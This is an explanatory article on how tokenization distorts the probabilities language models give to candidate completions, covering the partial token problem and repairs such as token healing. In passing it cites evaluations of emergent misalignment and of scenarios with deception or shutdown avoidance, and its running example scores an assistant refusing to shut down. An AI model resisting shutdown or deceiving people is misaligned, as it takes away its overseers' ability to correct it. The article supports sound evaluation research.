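# How tokenization distorts the probabilities language models assign to candidate completions

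## How a language model scores a candidate completion

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Chatbots write by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. Researchers can also use the probabilities directly. They fix a prompt, choose two or more possible continuations, called candidates, and compute the probability the model assigns to each. This is a common way to study a model's dispositions, meaning its tendencies towards one kind of behaviour over another. For example, researchers can test whether a model assigns more probability to an answer that admits a mistake or one that covers it up, or to a story in which an AI system accepts a shutdown or one in which it resists.

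A language model assigns probabilities directly to tokens and only indirectly to text. A token is a chunk of text from the model's fixed vocabulary, often a word or part of a word. The result of comparing completions therefore depends on details a reader wouldn't notice, such as which side of a boundary a space falls on.

### How text becomes tokens

GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). More recent models have larger vocabularies, and *SuperBPE* (Liu, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) reports about 130,000 tokens for Llama 3, 200,000 for GPT-4o and 250,000 for Gemma. Each token has a number, and the model receives only these numbers. In the vocabulary used for the examples in *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), " at" is token 379 and " the" is token 262.

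A tokenizer is a program that turns text into a sequence of tokens. *Faster Superword Tokenization* (Schmidt, Tanner and Pinter, 2026) reports that virtually all current large language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE). Philip Gage published BPE in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation systems, which at the time typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and handled other words poorly.

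A program builds a vocabulary from a large sample of text. The starting vocabulary is the single bytes (a byte is the basic unit of computer storage, and an English letter takes up one). The program counts every pair of neighbouring tokens in the sample, joins the most frequent pair into a new token, and makes that replacement everywhere. Then it counts again. If "t" followed by "he" is the most frequent pair at some point, every such pair becomes "the", and "the" enters the vocabulary. The process stops when the vocabulary reaches the size that the developers chose. The result is a list of merges in the order the program made them. The process uses no neural network, and the same sample always gives the same list.

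To tokenize a new text, the tokenizer replays that list from the top. Sennrich and colleagues give a toy version with four merges, learned from the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". They mark the end of a word with a dot. Here is what happens to "lower", which isn't among those four words:

```
l  o  w  e  r  ·      the starting characters
l  o  w  e  r·        merge 1: r + ·
lo  w  e  r·          merge 2: l + o
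low  e  r·            merge 3: lo + w
low  er·              merge 4: e + r·
```

No merge in the list joins "low" to "er·", so the word ends up as two tokens. The order of the merges also matters. If a merge of "w" and "e" came first, "we" would form before "low" could, and the word would become "lo", "we" and "r·".

A byte-pair encoding tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always splits a given text into the same tokens. This sequence is the text's canonical tokenization, which *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) defines formally. Other token sequences can spell the same text. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of " cat", which could be a single token, a space followed by "cat", or a space followed by "c" and "at". The number of these non-canonical alternatives grows exponentially with the length of the text.

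These all look the same on a screen, but they are different inputs to the model, and some models respond to them very differently. Zheng and colleagues took base models, which are trained only to predict text and not to act as assistants, and gave them ordinary English prompts broken into single characters. The replies were full of forms like "Yoou" and "haviin", and at most 32% of the words in them appeared on a list of the 10,000 most common English words. Models with further training as assistants did much better, but base models are the ones researchers most often test by probability, for reasons explained below.

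### Why English tokens carry their space in front

Before merging, the tokenizer splits the text into chunks that correspond roughly to words, numbers and punctuation marks, and merges can't cross the boundaries between chunks. In an example from Schmidt and colleagues, the sentence ending " can be hard." becomes " can", " be", " hard" and ".", with each space attached to the word after it.

Sennrich and colleagues ruled out merges across word boundaries for efficiency, since a program can then work from a table of distinct words and their counts. When Radford and colleagues built GPT-2's vocabulary, they found that BPE kept producing separate tokens for "dog.", "dog!" and "dog?", which wasted places in the vocabulary on variants of one word. They therefore stopped it from merging characters of different categories, such as letters and punctuation. They made an exception for spaces, because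 letting a space join a word compressed text much better and broke up few words. The rule for splitting text allows a space only at the front of a word or in a run of blank space, so a token that combines a space with a word always starts with the space.

Most words in running English text therefore begin with a leading-space token, such as " cat". The bare "cat" is a separate token with its own number, and the model learns about it from different contexts, such as the start of a document or just after an opening bracket. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (2024) divides the vocabulary into two sets, tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't. A word in running text is one token from the first set, followed by any tokens from the second set needed to finish it.

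Common words are usually single tokens. Schmidt and colleagues cite a figure of 75–90% for the share of chunks in a text that are single tokens after BPE has built its vocabulary. The rest are split into two or more tokens, sometimes for no visible reason. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, for example, 127 is one token, while 677 and 804 are two each.

Some newer tokenizers allow tokens to cross spaces. Liu and colleagues forbid this during the first part of building the vocabulary and then allow it, which produces tokens that span several words. Their tokenizer encodes "By the way, I am a fan of the Milky Way." in 7 tokens, while ordinary BPE uses 13.

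### From tokens to a score

At each position the model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To get the probability of a longer sequence, multiply: the probability of the first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. This is the chain rule of probability. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms and add. For a prompt x and a candidate y made of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, the score is

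log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₘ | x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

Probabilities are never above 1, so every term is zero or negative, and a score closer to zero means a more probable candidate.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) describe in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* how their widely used testing tool, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, scores a candidate. The tool joins the tokens of the prompt and the candidate, leaves off the last one, and runs the model once on the rest, without generating any text. One run is enough even for a candidate of forty tokens, because it yields a prediction at every position. The tool then looks up the log-probability that the model gave to each of the candidate's actual tokens and adds them up.

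Later sections will reuse the following invented example. The prompt is "Asked to shut down, the assistant". The preferred candidate is " complied." and the dispreferred one is " refused to stop." (both with a leading space). Suppose the tokenizer has a single token for every word. The prompt is then seven tokens: "Asked", " to", " shut", " down", ",", " the" and " assistant". The log-probabilities below are made up but plausible in size.

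| Candidate | Token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| " complied." | " complied" | −4.2 | 1.5% |
| | "." | −1.3 | 27% |
| | **Score** | **−5.5** | **0.41%** |
| " refused to stop." | " refused" | −3.4 | 3.3% |
| | " to" | −0.3 | 74% |
| | " stop" | −3.0 | 5.0% |
| | "." | −0.8 | 45% |
| | **Score** | **−7.5** | **0.055%** |

The margin is the score of the preferred candidate minus the score of the dispreferred one, here −5.5 − (−7.5) = 2.0. Scores are natural logarithms, measured in nats, so raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the margin gives the ratio of the two probabilities. A margin of 2.0 nats means the compliant ending is about 7.4 times as probable as the refusal. A margin of 0.7 nats corresponds to a factor of about 2, 1 nat to about 2.7, 2.3 nats to about 10, and 4.6 nats to about 100, so a few nats can make a comparison look decisive or distort it.

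Together, the two endings in the example have less than half a percent of the probability the model assigns to possible endings after this prompt. The margin compares only these two and leaves out the endings that nobody scored. The ranking also depends on scoring the whole ending. On the first token alone, " refused" is more than twice as probable as " complied", and the order reverses only when the later words are included.

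Researchers use margins of this kind to study emergent misalignment, an effect in which further training on a narrow harmful task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) pairs each prompt with one misaligned and one aligned continuation of matched length and takes the difference in average log-probability. It subtracts in the opposite direction, misaligned minus aligned, so a positive margin means the model favors the misaligned continuation. Where it can, the paper also tracks the two averages separately, because the margin can rise either when misaligned answers become more probable or when aligned ones become less probable for reasons unrelated to misalignment.

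### Answer texts and option letters

So far the candidates have been full answer texts. The other common design is a multiple-choice question, in which the prompt lists the answers with letters and the researcher scores only the letters. For the invented example, the prompt would describe the situation, list "(A) complied" and "(B) refused to stop", and end just before the answer letter. The researcher would then compare the probabilities of "A" and "B".

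In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) give base models personality tests that are answered by letter. Each prompt ends with "Choice: (" and the letter with the highest log-probability counts as the model's answer. Their main test has 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned and a misaligned action. Many of the misaligned actions involve deception or avoiding shutdown.

Scoring answer letters avoids much of the trouble with tokenization because each letter is a single token, so neither answer is longer than the other. But the model has to connect each letter with the text beside it, and weaker models often can't. Tice and colleagues added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to the training data so that their models would know the format. They also averaged over both orders of the answers because models can be biased towards one position.

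Biderman and colleagues measured how much the design matters on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. Nearly all the questions have four options, so guessing would get about 25% right.

| Model | Scoring the answer text | Scoring the letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon-7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama-2-7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
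| Mixtral-8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

Falcon-7B does no better than chance with letters but clearly better than chance with answer texts, so the letter format fails to measure whatever science knowledge the model has. For the Mistral models, the answer-text format loses much more information than the letter format. One likely reason is that the prompt in the answer-text format doesn't list the alternatives. A hybrid format lists the options in the prompt and then scores their full texts.

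These models are old, but newer work shows the same pattern. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) compared test designs on 26 small models in four languages and on three larger ones. Scoring the answer text gave a more useful signal for the small models, but scoring the letters became more competitive as model size increased. When they ranked six Norwegian models under two test designs that differed in format and several other settings, the second ranking largely reversed the first.

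### Why researchers score base models

The alternative to scoring, asking the model a question and reading what it writes, often fails with a base model. A base model continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes another question, as on an exam paper. Biderman and colleagues point out that scoring can rank such models usefully even when they can't generate good text.

Written answers also have to be graded, usually by another language model. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) sample ten answers to each open-ended prompt, have two judge models grade them from 0 to 100, and count grades below 30 as misaligned. They acknowledge that such rates can shift with the choice of judge and threshold, so they also test other thresholds. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the judge gave only about ten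 distinct grades, so a cutoff at 30 mostly measured how often it gave one particular grade. A margin varies smoothly and can reflect changes too small to alter a grade.

A margin is not a rate of behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a margin but cautions that it does not directly estimate how often a model will generate misaligned answers, so the study also samples and grades free-form answers. This kind of work is also mostly limited to models with public weights, because many companies that sell access to their models withhold log-probabilities or heavily restrict them.

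### Four choices behind the number

Anyone who reports that " complied." beats " refused to stop." by 2.0 nats has made four choices that the number doesn't reveal.

The cut is the point where the prompt stops and the candidate starts. In the example, it falls between two words. Biderman and colleagues warn that tokenizing a prompt and an answer separately doesn't always give the same tokens as tokenizing them together. If the prompt had stopped at "the assistant comp", the model could no longer have chosen the token " complied" to finish the word, which is a case of the partial token problem.

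The space before "complied" belongs to the candidate here. The lm-evaluation-harness documentation, *LM Base Class*, follows the same rule, with "hello" as a context and " world" as its continuation. If the space moves to the end of the prompt, the full text stays the same, but the first token to score becomes "complied" without the space, which is a different token with a different probability.

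The token count matters because the score is a sum. " complied." has two terms and " refused to stop." has four, and every extra term can only lower the total. Some researchers compensate by dividing the score by the number of tokens, which is called length normalization. *Assert, don't describe* (2026), a study of how models reason about animal welfare, uses it because the study's aligned and misaligned answers differ by about 1.26 tokens. In the invented example, dividing gives −2.75 for compliance and about −1.88 for refusal, so refusal scores higher.

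The last choice is which tokenization to score. The score of −5.5 covers only the canonical token sequence. The model also gives some probability to every other sequence that spells the same ending, such as " comp" followed by "lied". The probability of the text itself is the sum over all the sequences, including the canonical one, and is called the marginal probability.

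## Prompts that end in the middle of a token

Splitting a text into a prompt and a candidate forces a token boundary at the split, since no token can span both. Often the tokenizer would have put a boundary there anyway, and the split does no harm. Otherwise, the model scores a token sequence that never occurs in its training data.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Are you going to finish that?*, call this the partial token problem. (Other papers call it the prompt boundary problem or tokenization bias.) A cut is clean if it meets this condition:

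tokens(prompt) + tokens(candidate) = tokens(prompt + candidate)

The left side is the result of tokenizing the two pieces separately and joining their tokens, and the right side is the result of tokenizing the whole text at once. "Asked to shut down, the assistant" and " complied." meet the condition, but "Asked to shut down, the assistant comp" and "lied." don't, because " complied" is a single token in the whole text.

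With byte-pair encoding, checking the two tokens that meet at the cut is enough to tell whether the joined sequence is canonical. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sequence is canonical exactly when no merge crosses a boundary between neighbouring tokens. The proof covers only the merging step. Before merging, the tokenizer splits text into chunks, which can cause separate problems, as an example with line breaks will show.

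### The same text, 17 nats apart

Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with the prompt " natural language processin" and the candidate "g", using Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They compute the probability of the text in two ways:

| Token sequence | Probability |
|---|---|
| " natural", " language", " processing" | 4.77 × 10⁻⁸ |
| " natural", " language", " process", "in", "g" | 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

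Both rows spell the same three words, but the first is about 30 million times as probable, a difference of about 17 nats. By comparison, the margin between complying and refusing in the invented example was 2 nats.

Only about 6 of the 17 nats would affect a comparison of candidates. After " natural language", the model gives " processing" a probability of 0.788 and the pair " process", "in" only 1.35 × 10⁻⁵. That difference accounts for about 11 nats, which cancel out of any margin because every candidate shares the prompt. The other 6 nats fall on the candidate. After " process" and "in", the model gives "g" a probability of 0.002, a score of −6.2. The right score would be very close to 0, because by the model's own figures almost every text that starts with "natural language processin" goes on to "processing".

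Hayase and colleagues found the same thing with OLMo 2 1B, an open model. After the prompt "Hello wor", the model gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. After "Hello" alone, it gives " world" a probability of 0.03. Adding three correct letters should make the ending more probable, but it makes the ending 60 times less probable.

### Why the rest of the word becomes improbable

Models train on canonical sequences. Wherever the training data has the word "processing" after a space, the tokenizer has used the single token " processing", so the token "g" never follows the tokens " process" and "in". Other tokens do, such as the apostrophe in the dialect spelling "processin'". A well-trained model therefore learns from the two tokens at the end of the prompt that the word isn't "processing", which the letters alone don't show.

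Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, illustrate the effect with a language that has two letters, A and B, and three tokens, "AA", "A" and "B". Their tokenizer always takes the longest token that fits, though they also analyse byte-pair encoding. Suppose the letter after an A is another A 70% of the time and a B 30% of the time. A perfectly trained model given the prompt "A" will still predict B with certainty, because the tokenizer would have used "AA" if the next letter had been an A. A lone "A" token in the middle of a text therefore always has a "B" after it.

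The error here comes from treating the model's correct token predictions as predictions about letters, which is why Phan and colleagues conclude that more training data can't fix it. They also trained a small model on text from a random source of this kind. Reading letter probabilities directly from its token predictions gave badly wrong values, including zeros.

*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (2024) gives a general definition of this problem. Tokenization bias occurs when the probability that the next byte is "c", given the prompt's text, differs from the total probability of all next tokens that start with "c", given the prompt's tokens. The paper describes this bias as common in tools that fill a gap in existing code, where the text before the gap can stop anywhere.

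In a real model, the impossible continuation gets a small probability rather than zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* attributes this partly to the final step of the network, which gives every token some positive probability. So a researcher who scores "g" after "processin" gets no error message, just a low score that looks like any other.

### How a bad cut changes a margin

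Ending a prompt in the middle of a token generally doesn't lower every candidate's score by the same amount, so it can change the margins between candidates. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) uses this effect to define the problem. If two candidates begin with the same letters, moving those letters into the prompt should not change the ratio of the candidates' probabilities, because both full texts stay the same. If the ratio does change, the prompting method has the problem.

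We can show how this goes wrong by adding a candidate, " complained", to the invented example. The example's vocabulary has no token for it, so the tokenizer splits it into " comp" and "lained", while " complied" is still one token. The numbers are again made up, though the penalty for "lied" is consistent with the measurements below.

| Word | Score if the prompt ends in "the assistant" | Score if the prompt ends in "the assistant comp" |
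|---|---|---|
| complied | −4.2 | −8.5 |
| complained | −5.2 − 1.0 = −6.2 | −1.0 |
| **Margin** | **2.0** | **−7.5** |

With the first prompt, complying is about 7 times as probable as complaining, but with the second it is about 1,800 times less probable. The model's tendencies haven't changed. The probabilities shift because the second prompt ends inside a token of " complied" but at a token boundary in " complained".

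A prompt that ends in the middle of a token can also cause a model to misspell a word. When Vieira and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "Hello, worl", the most probable next token was "wide", which produced "Hello, worlwide".

### Why English prompts mostly escape

Few researchers would end a prompt in the middle of a word, as in "processin". An English prompt that ends on a whole word, with no space after it, normally ends on a token boundary too, because the next token starts with the space before the next word. A space at the end of the prompt is cut off from the word it would normally share a token with. Chat systems are also protected, because a special marker separates the user's message from the reply, but a base model continuing plain text has no such marker.

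Hayase and colleagues' experiments with random cuts suggest how much the protection helps. They estimate that a random position in OLMo 2's training text falls inside a word about 80% of the time. When they cut 100,000 documents at random positions, OLMo 2 1B gave the correct next character an average log-probability of −4.81. When they moved each cut back to a token boundary and let the model predict tokens as usual, the average was about −0.59 per character. For Qwen3 1.7B on Chinese text, the two averages were −3.79 and about −2.42.

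English prompts can cause problems even when they end on a whole word or a complete line. Most tokenizers can merge adjacent punctuation marks, so a prompt that ends in a full stop can be a problem if the candidate opens with a closing quotation mark. For line breaks, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* gives the example of "Hi," followed by two line breaks. GPT-2's tokenizer turns the two breaks into one token if the text ends there, but into two tokens if the word "I" comes next. A GPT-2 prompt that ends with a blank line therefore fails the condition for a clean cut, even though no token crosses the cut.

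Tokenizers that allow tokens to span several words, such as the one in *SuperBPE*, could remove most of the protection that comes from ending a prompt after a whole word. Suppose " refused to" were a single token. A prompt ending in "the assistant refused" would look natural, but the candidate " to stop." would get an artificially low score. Common phrases are the most likely to become such tokens, and also the most likely to appear in a test. Xu et al. and Hayase et al. both warn about this, but neither measures it for English.

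### Chinese, German and code

In Chinese, a prompt can end with a complete word and still stop inside a token. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a tokenizer can join the end of one word to the start of the next. Some vocabularies have a single token for 是一个 ("is a"), and a prompt ending in 是 ("is") can stop inside it. German has a milder version of the problem because it writes compounds as one word. "Eigelb" (egg yolk) consists of "Ei" (egg) and "gelb" (yellow), but a tokenizer may split it into " E", "igel" and "b", so a prompt ending in "Ei" can stop inside "igel". The same can happen in code, where strings of punctuation such as "():" are often one token.

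Xu and colleagues measured how often a natural boundary falls inside a token. They took 1,000 entries each from the Chinese and German Wikipedias and used standard programs to find word boundaries and split German compounds. For code, they took 200 snippets in each of six programming languages and counted the end of every punctuation mark as a boundary.

| Tokenizer | Chinese | German | Code (range over six languages) |
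|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 20.0% | 6.5% | 52.5–68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.4% | 4.4% | 50.1–63.6% |
| Hunyuan | 24.9% | 37.2% | 51.3–66.3% |
| Llama 3 | 24.5% | 37.8% | 52.5–68.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 14.9% | 8.1% | 52.5–68.1% |
| Mistral Nemo | 18.1% | 5.5% | 51.0–65.7% |
| Gemma | 14.1% | 3.4% | 16.2–32.8% |

In the German column, two tokenizers are above 37% and the rest are below 9%. A large Chinese vocabulary doesn't predict the Chinese rate. Hunyuan has about ten times as many Chinese tokens as Llama 3, but their Chinese rates are almost the same.

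### What a bad cut costs

Xu and colleagues measured the damage using prompts with only one right continuation. They gave each model a sentence, asked it to repeat the sentence word for word, and supplied the beginning of the repetition, which stopped at a natural boundary that fell inside a token. For comparison, they also moved the cut back to the start of that token. The Chinese and German sentences came from a translation dataset and the code from a set of short Python problems.

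They recorded how often the model's most probable continuation was correct, and the log-probability of the correct next token. This is the whole token when the cut is clean and the first token of the remaining text when it isn't. The log-probabilities appear to be natural logarithms, since a drop of about 7 nats is a factor of about 1,000, which matches the paper's summary of the effect as three orders of magnitude.

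| Text | Model | Correct, clean cut | Correct, cut inside a token | Average drop in log-probability | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen3-32B | 93.9% | 15.4% | 7.49 | 1,800 |
| | Hunyuan-4B | 94.0% | 16.4% | 7.04 | 1,100 |
| German | Qwen3-32B | 89.5% | 16.4% | 6.61 | 740 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 88.4% | 27.1% | 4.18 | 65 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 85.2% | 22.4% | 3.65 | 38 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 96.6% | 17.8% | 6.17 | 480 |
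| | Mistral Nemo | 89.0% | 17.8% | 4.15 | 63 |
| Code | Qwen3-32B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 7.53 | 1,900 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 5.2% | 6.83 | 930 |
| | OLMo-2-7B | 99.3% | 6.7% | 6.85 | 940 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 99.6% | 4.0% | 2.26 | 10 |
| | Mistral Nemo | 99.8% | 5.0% | 6.92 | 1,000 |

Copying a sentence from a few lines earlier is among the easiest language tasks, yet the models mostly failed at it. If anything, the drops understate the distortion, because the prompt that stops inside a token contains more of the answer, which should have made the rest more probable. Gemma's result on code also shows that a relatively small drop in probability can greatly reduce accuracy. The correct token became only 10 times less probable on average, but that is enough to let another token overtake one that started out almost certain.

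Some of the errors changed the meaning. One German sentence contained "Steinstufen" (stone steps), and the prompt stopped after "Stein". Qwen3-32B continued with "platten", producing "Steinplatten" (stone slabs). When the prompt ended at the preceding token boundary instead, the model copied the word correctly. In other cases the models added a space, skipped a character or chose a different wording with the same meaning. The errors that change the meaning are the worrying ones for anyone comparing candidates by meaning, because the shift in probability looks like a preference for one statement over another.

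The repetition task is artificial, so Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with translation from English and with writing code from a description. These tasks can have several correct continuations, and even with a clean cut the models matched the expected one only 36–76% of the time. Cutting inside a token lowered that rate by 31–71 percentage points. Qwen3-32B's average drop in Chinese rose to 9.6 nats. The only small drop was Gemma's on code, at 0.8 nats. The problem extends beyond copying, but its size depends a lot on the model and the kind of text, so no single correction factor would work for all of them.

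### Larger models do no better

Xu and colleagues compared different sizes within several model families and found that when prompts ended in the middle of a token, the larger models lost at least as much accuracy and log-probability as the smaller ones. Many other weaknesses of language models shrink as the models grow.

They suggest that larger models have learned more accurately how the tokenizer splits text, so better training would make the distortion worse. A larger model gives "g" a lower probability after " process" and "in" because it has learned more accurately which token sequences occur. They don't test this hypothesis directly, but it fits the two-letter example, in which a perfect model gives the split continuation a probability of exactly zero.

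Changing the training data might help. DeepSeek-V3's developers randomly split some of the tokens that combine several punctuation marks, so that the model would see both the whole and the split versions. They published no experiment that isolates the effect. Xu and colleagues point out that random splitting uses more tokens for the same text and spreads the text's probability over more token sequences. They prefer to leave training unchanged and repair the prompt at inference time.

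### Reading unusual tokens and predicting them

These failures seem to clash with evidence that models understand unusual tokenizations well. Zheng and colleagues gave three assistant models the questions from 20 benchmarks, mostly in English, with the text broken into non-canonical tokens. The models kept most of their normal performance:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
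| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1% | 62.0% |

An unusual tokenization can even help. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left. When Zheng and colleagues grouped them from the right, as people do, the model's accuracy on sums with ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

Non-canonical tokenization lowers scores more in other languages. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (Ghosh and Jyothi, 2026) tested models on six tasks in 27 languages. With random tokenizations, Gemma-3-12B lost an average of 9.9% of its normal score, Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8%. When the text was split into single characters, the losses were 20.9%, 16.1% and 41.0%, respectively.

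Part of the loss could come from the extra tokens, so Ghosh and Jyothi also tried non-canonical versions with at most 5% more tokens than the canonical ones. They report that the loss largely persists, but this is true only of some languages. On a set of science questions, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian and from 78.3% to 73.0% in Arabic, but barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%) and French (80.9% to 81.3%).

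In all of these experiments, the unusual tokens are in the model's input, and the model can answer in ordinary tokens. Zheng and colleagues observe that it does so consistently, and they describe models as able to understand non-canonical sequences but very unlikely to generate them. In the partial token problem, the prompt's last tokens, " process" and "in", are the canonical tokenization of "processin", and the model processes them without difficulty. The sequence becomes unusual only when the candidate "g" is added. Every time " process" and "in" occurred together in training, some token other than "g" came next, so training pushed the probability of "g" down. By contrast, questions spelled out in single characters never appeared in training, so the model has learned no particular response to them and can use what it learned about spelling.

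Larger models got better at reading unusual tokens, but Xu and colleagues' larger models got no better at predicting them. When Ghosh and Jyothi moved from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to a 14-billion-parameter one, the loss from random tokenization fell from 14.6% to 10.8% on questions about a passage and from 21.1% to 16.2% on mathematics problems.

Reading and predicting are harder to separate in base models. Zheng and colleagues asked the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat words given in non-canonical tokens, and it got 90.8% right, almost the same as the assistant version's 92.0%, so it recognises the words. But when asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing a real misspelling and a correctly spelled word in non-canonical tokens, it did no better than guessing. They think that base models take non-canonical tokens for spelling mistakes and continue in the same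 style, which would explain the garbled replies described in the previous section.

Assistant training fixed this only when a marker separated the question from the reply. After training without the marker, 7% of the words in the replies were spelled correctly, compared with 79% after normal training. A test that scores candidates with a base model has no such marker, so unusual tokens anywhere in its prompt, not just at the cut, could shift the candidates' scores.

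## Repairing a badly cut prompt

Repairs for a badly cut prompt keep the prompt's text unchanged but leave open which tokens spell the end of it. The simplest repair, token healing, reopens the choice of the last token. More thorough methods add up the probabilities of every token sequence that fits the prompt.

### Token healing

Lundberg and Ribeiro (2023), in *The Art of Prompt Design*, describe token healing, which they built into Guidance, a program for controlling what language models write. Their main example is a web address. They gave StableLM, a small open model, this prompt:

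`The link is <a href="http:`

StableLM was given a prompt that ended at the colon in a web address. Two slashes should have come next, but the model wrote a space, which made the address invalid. StableLM's vocabulary has a single token for "://" (number 1358), so ending the prompt with the token for the colon alone (number 27) cut that token short and made the slashes improbable.

Token healing works like this:

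1. Tokenize the prompt as usual.
2. Remove the last token, but remember its text.
3. Let the model choose the next token, but only from tokens that begin with the removed text.
4. Continue as usual.

In the example, step 2 removes the colon, so the prompt now ends in "http". Step 3 limits the choice to the 34 tokens in StableLM's vocabulary that start with a colon. The model picks "://" and finishes the address correctly. The plain colon is still one of the 34, so the model can choose it again if the original boundary was right.

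Lundberg and Ribeiro found that about 70% of StableLM's 10,000 most common tokens are prefixes of longer tokens. When a prompt ends in one of these prefixes, the model can't use the longer tokens. For example, ending a prompt in "http" makes "https" less probable. With token healing, the model sometimes wrote "https" addresses after that prompt.

As originally described, token healing removes exactly one token, but Guidance's current documentation, *Token healing*, says "one or more". Guidance offers the feature only for models that it can run directly, because it has to restrict which tokens the model can choose.

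### From generating to scoring

Token healing is a way to generate text. A researcher who compares candidates already has the text and needs its probability. Vieira and colleagues and Hayase and colleagues both define the right quantity as a ratio:

P(candidate | prompt) = P(output begins with prompt + candidate) / P(output begins with prompt)

The numerator and denominator of this fraction are both prefix probabilities, meaning the probability that a model's output begins with a given text, whichever tokens spell it and whatever comes after. The numerator treats the prompt and the candidate as one continuous text, so a token doesn't have to end where the prompt does.

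The previous section's invented example shows how this works. The prompt ended in "the assistant comp", and the candidates were "lied" and "lained". Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens that begin with " comp", and the model gives them these probabilities after "the assistant":

| Next token | Probability |
|---|---|
| " complied" | 1.50% |
| " completed" | 0.90% |
| " comp" | 0.55% |
| **Total** | **2.95%** |

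After " comp", the model assigns a probability of 36.8% to "lained" and 0.02% to "lied". These are the same numbers as before, written as probabilities instead of logarithms, except for " completed", which is new.

The total, 2.95%, is the probability that the text after "the assistant" begins with " comp". That is the bottom of the fraction. (We can ignore everything up to "the assistant", since it multiplies the top and the bottom equally.) For "lied", the top is the 1.50% from " complied" plus a negligible amount from " comp" followed by "lied". For "lained", the top is 0.55% × 36.8%, or about 0.20%. Dividing and taking logarithms gives the repaired scores:

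| Candidate | Score without repair | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|
| "lied" | −8.5 | −0.68 |
| "lained" | −1.0 | −2.68 |
| **Margin** | **−7.5** | **2.0** |

The repaired margin is 2.0, the same as when the prompt ended after "the assistant". Token healing gives the same result here. It removes " comp", rescales the three probabilities so that they add up to 100%, and continues from there, which is the same division.

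The denominator is the same for both candidates, so it cancels out of the margin. A researcher who needs only the margin can therefore skip the special methods and instead join the prompt to each candidate, tokenize each full text as a whole, and sum its log-probabilities from the first token where the two texts differ. This shortcut counts only the canonical tokenization of each full text and ignores tokens that run past the end of a candidate, but it removes the error that the cut caused.

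The denominator matters when a researcher wants a candidate's absolute probability, but it can include outputs the researcher didn't intend. For example, the prefix probability of "the assistant" includes outputs that begin with "the assistants". If the researcher means the prompt to end with a complete word, the ordinary token-level score may be closer to what they want to measure.

### When removing one token isn't enough

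Token healing also fails on the prompt "Hello, worl", which made GPT-2 write "worlwide". The prompt's last two tokens are " wor" and "l". Healing removes "l" and requires the next token to begin with "l". After " wor", the most probable such token is "l" itself, so the model restores the original prompt. Vieira and colleagues explain that the model could generate the token " world" only if healing also removed " wor".

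Sometimes the cut also changes an earlier token boundary. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* gives an example with CodeLlama-7B, in which a program used a variable named after the Collatz conjecture and the prompt stopped after "colla". The tokenizer splits "collatz" into "coll" and "atz", but it splits "colla" into "col" and "la". Without a repair, the model wrote "collazt". Token healing removes "la" but keeps "col", so the model still couldn't use the token "coll", and it wrote "collapse". Adding up the probabilities of all the token sequences that fit the prompt produced the correct name, "collatz".

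In another example from the same paper, a program contained the misspelled variable name "delimeter", and the prompt stopped after "delim". With healing, the model wrote the correct English spelling, "delimiter", which broke the program because no variable had that name. The summing method reproduced the misspelling. A researcher could easily miss the error that healing introduced, since the wrong name is spelled correctly.

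A method called token alignment tries to repair the prompt by removing several tokens and making the model generate the removed text again, one token at a time, allowing only tokens that match it. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities* shows that this distorts the probabilities in a new way.

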